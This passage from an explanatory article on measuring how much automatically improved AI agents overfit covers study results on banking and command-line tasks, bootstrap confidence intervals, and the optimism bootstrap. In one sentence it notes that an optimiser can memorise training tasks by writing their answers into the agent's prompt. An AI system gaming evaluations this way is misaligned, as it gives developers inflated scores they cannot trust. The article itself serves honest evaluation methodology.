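In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 automatically improved agents on 97 banking tasks and 89 command-line tasks. They split the banking tasks into 50 for training, 20 for validation and 27 for testing, and the command-line tasks into 50, 19 and 20. They ran each finished agent eight times on every task. The table shows the average change in success rate from the starting agent, calculated from their results for eight agents per benchmark.

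| Benchmark | Training tasks | Validation tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | +2.6 points | +4.0 points | +1.1 points |
| Command line | +2.9 points | −3.0 points | +2.1 points |

On the banking tasks, the agents improved more on the tasks that guided the search than on the test tasks, as one would expect from optimism. On the command-line tasks, surprisingly, six of the eight agents did worse than their starting agent when Wang and colleagues reran them on the validation tasks, even though the search had used the validation scores. A version that scores best on 19 tasks may have had a lucky run, and eight new runs remove that luck. But the sets are small and all eight agents faced the same tasks, so differences of a few points could also be chance.

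Neither VeRO nor *Beneath the Surface* measured how an agent's performance depends on the number of training tasks. Ursekar and colleagues instead varied the number of evaluations the optimiser could run. Their results therefore don't show how much an agent would gain if its developer also used the test tasks to improve it, or whether that gain would shrink in proportion to 1/n.

### Two uses of the bootstrap for agents

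A developer can bootstrap an agent's test scores with little computation. If the agent solved 60 of 100 tasks, the developer draws 100 results with replacement, calculates the success rate, and repeats this many times. The standard deviation of these rates is about 4.9 percentage points, the same as the binomial formula gives. It measures the noise from having only 100 tasks, but it can't reveal selection bias or overfitting because the agent never changes. If 60% was the highest score among ten versions, the bootstrap confidence interval is centred on an inflated estimate.

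Nie and colleagues tested a method of this kind, in which they trained each policy once and resampled only the validation records. It selected worse policies than five repeated splits did.

Estimating optimism requires repeating the optimisation. For an agent, the optimism bootstrap reruns the whole process, including the choice of a final version, on each bootstrap sample of tasks. None of the three agent studies does this. Ursekar et al. and Hambardzumyan et al. repeated their main experiments three times, but split the data the same way each time.

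Cost is an obstacle to using the bootstrap. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, one run of an existing improvement method cost between about $720 and $2,370, so fifty bootstrap runs would cost between about $36,000 and $119,000 for a single agent.

An optimiser can also memorise its training tasks by writing their answers into the agent's prompt, and the optimism bootstrap would then fail as it does for nearest neighbours. Scoring each agent only on tasks absent from its bootstrap sample is safer, though the estimate is pessimistic. As with tuning inside a bootstrap sample, all copies of a task have to stay on the same side of any validation split.

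A developer who has kept every version's result on every task can estimate part of the optimism without rerunning any agent. For each bootstrap sample of tasks, the developer picks the version that scores best on the sample and looks up its score on the tasks left out. Over many samples, the average gap between the two scores shows how much choosing the best version inflates its score. This estimate misses any overfitting that occurred while the optimiser was writing the versions, because every version may already reflect all of the tasks.
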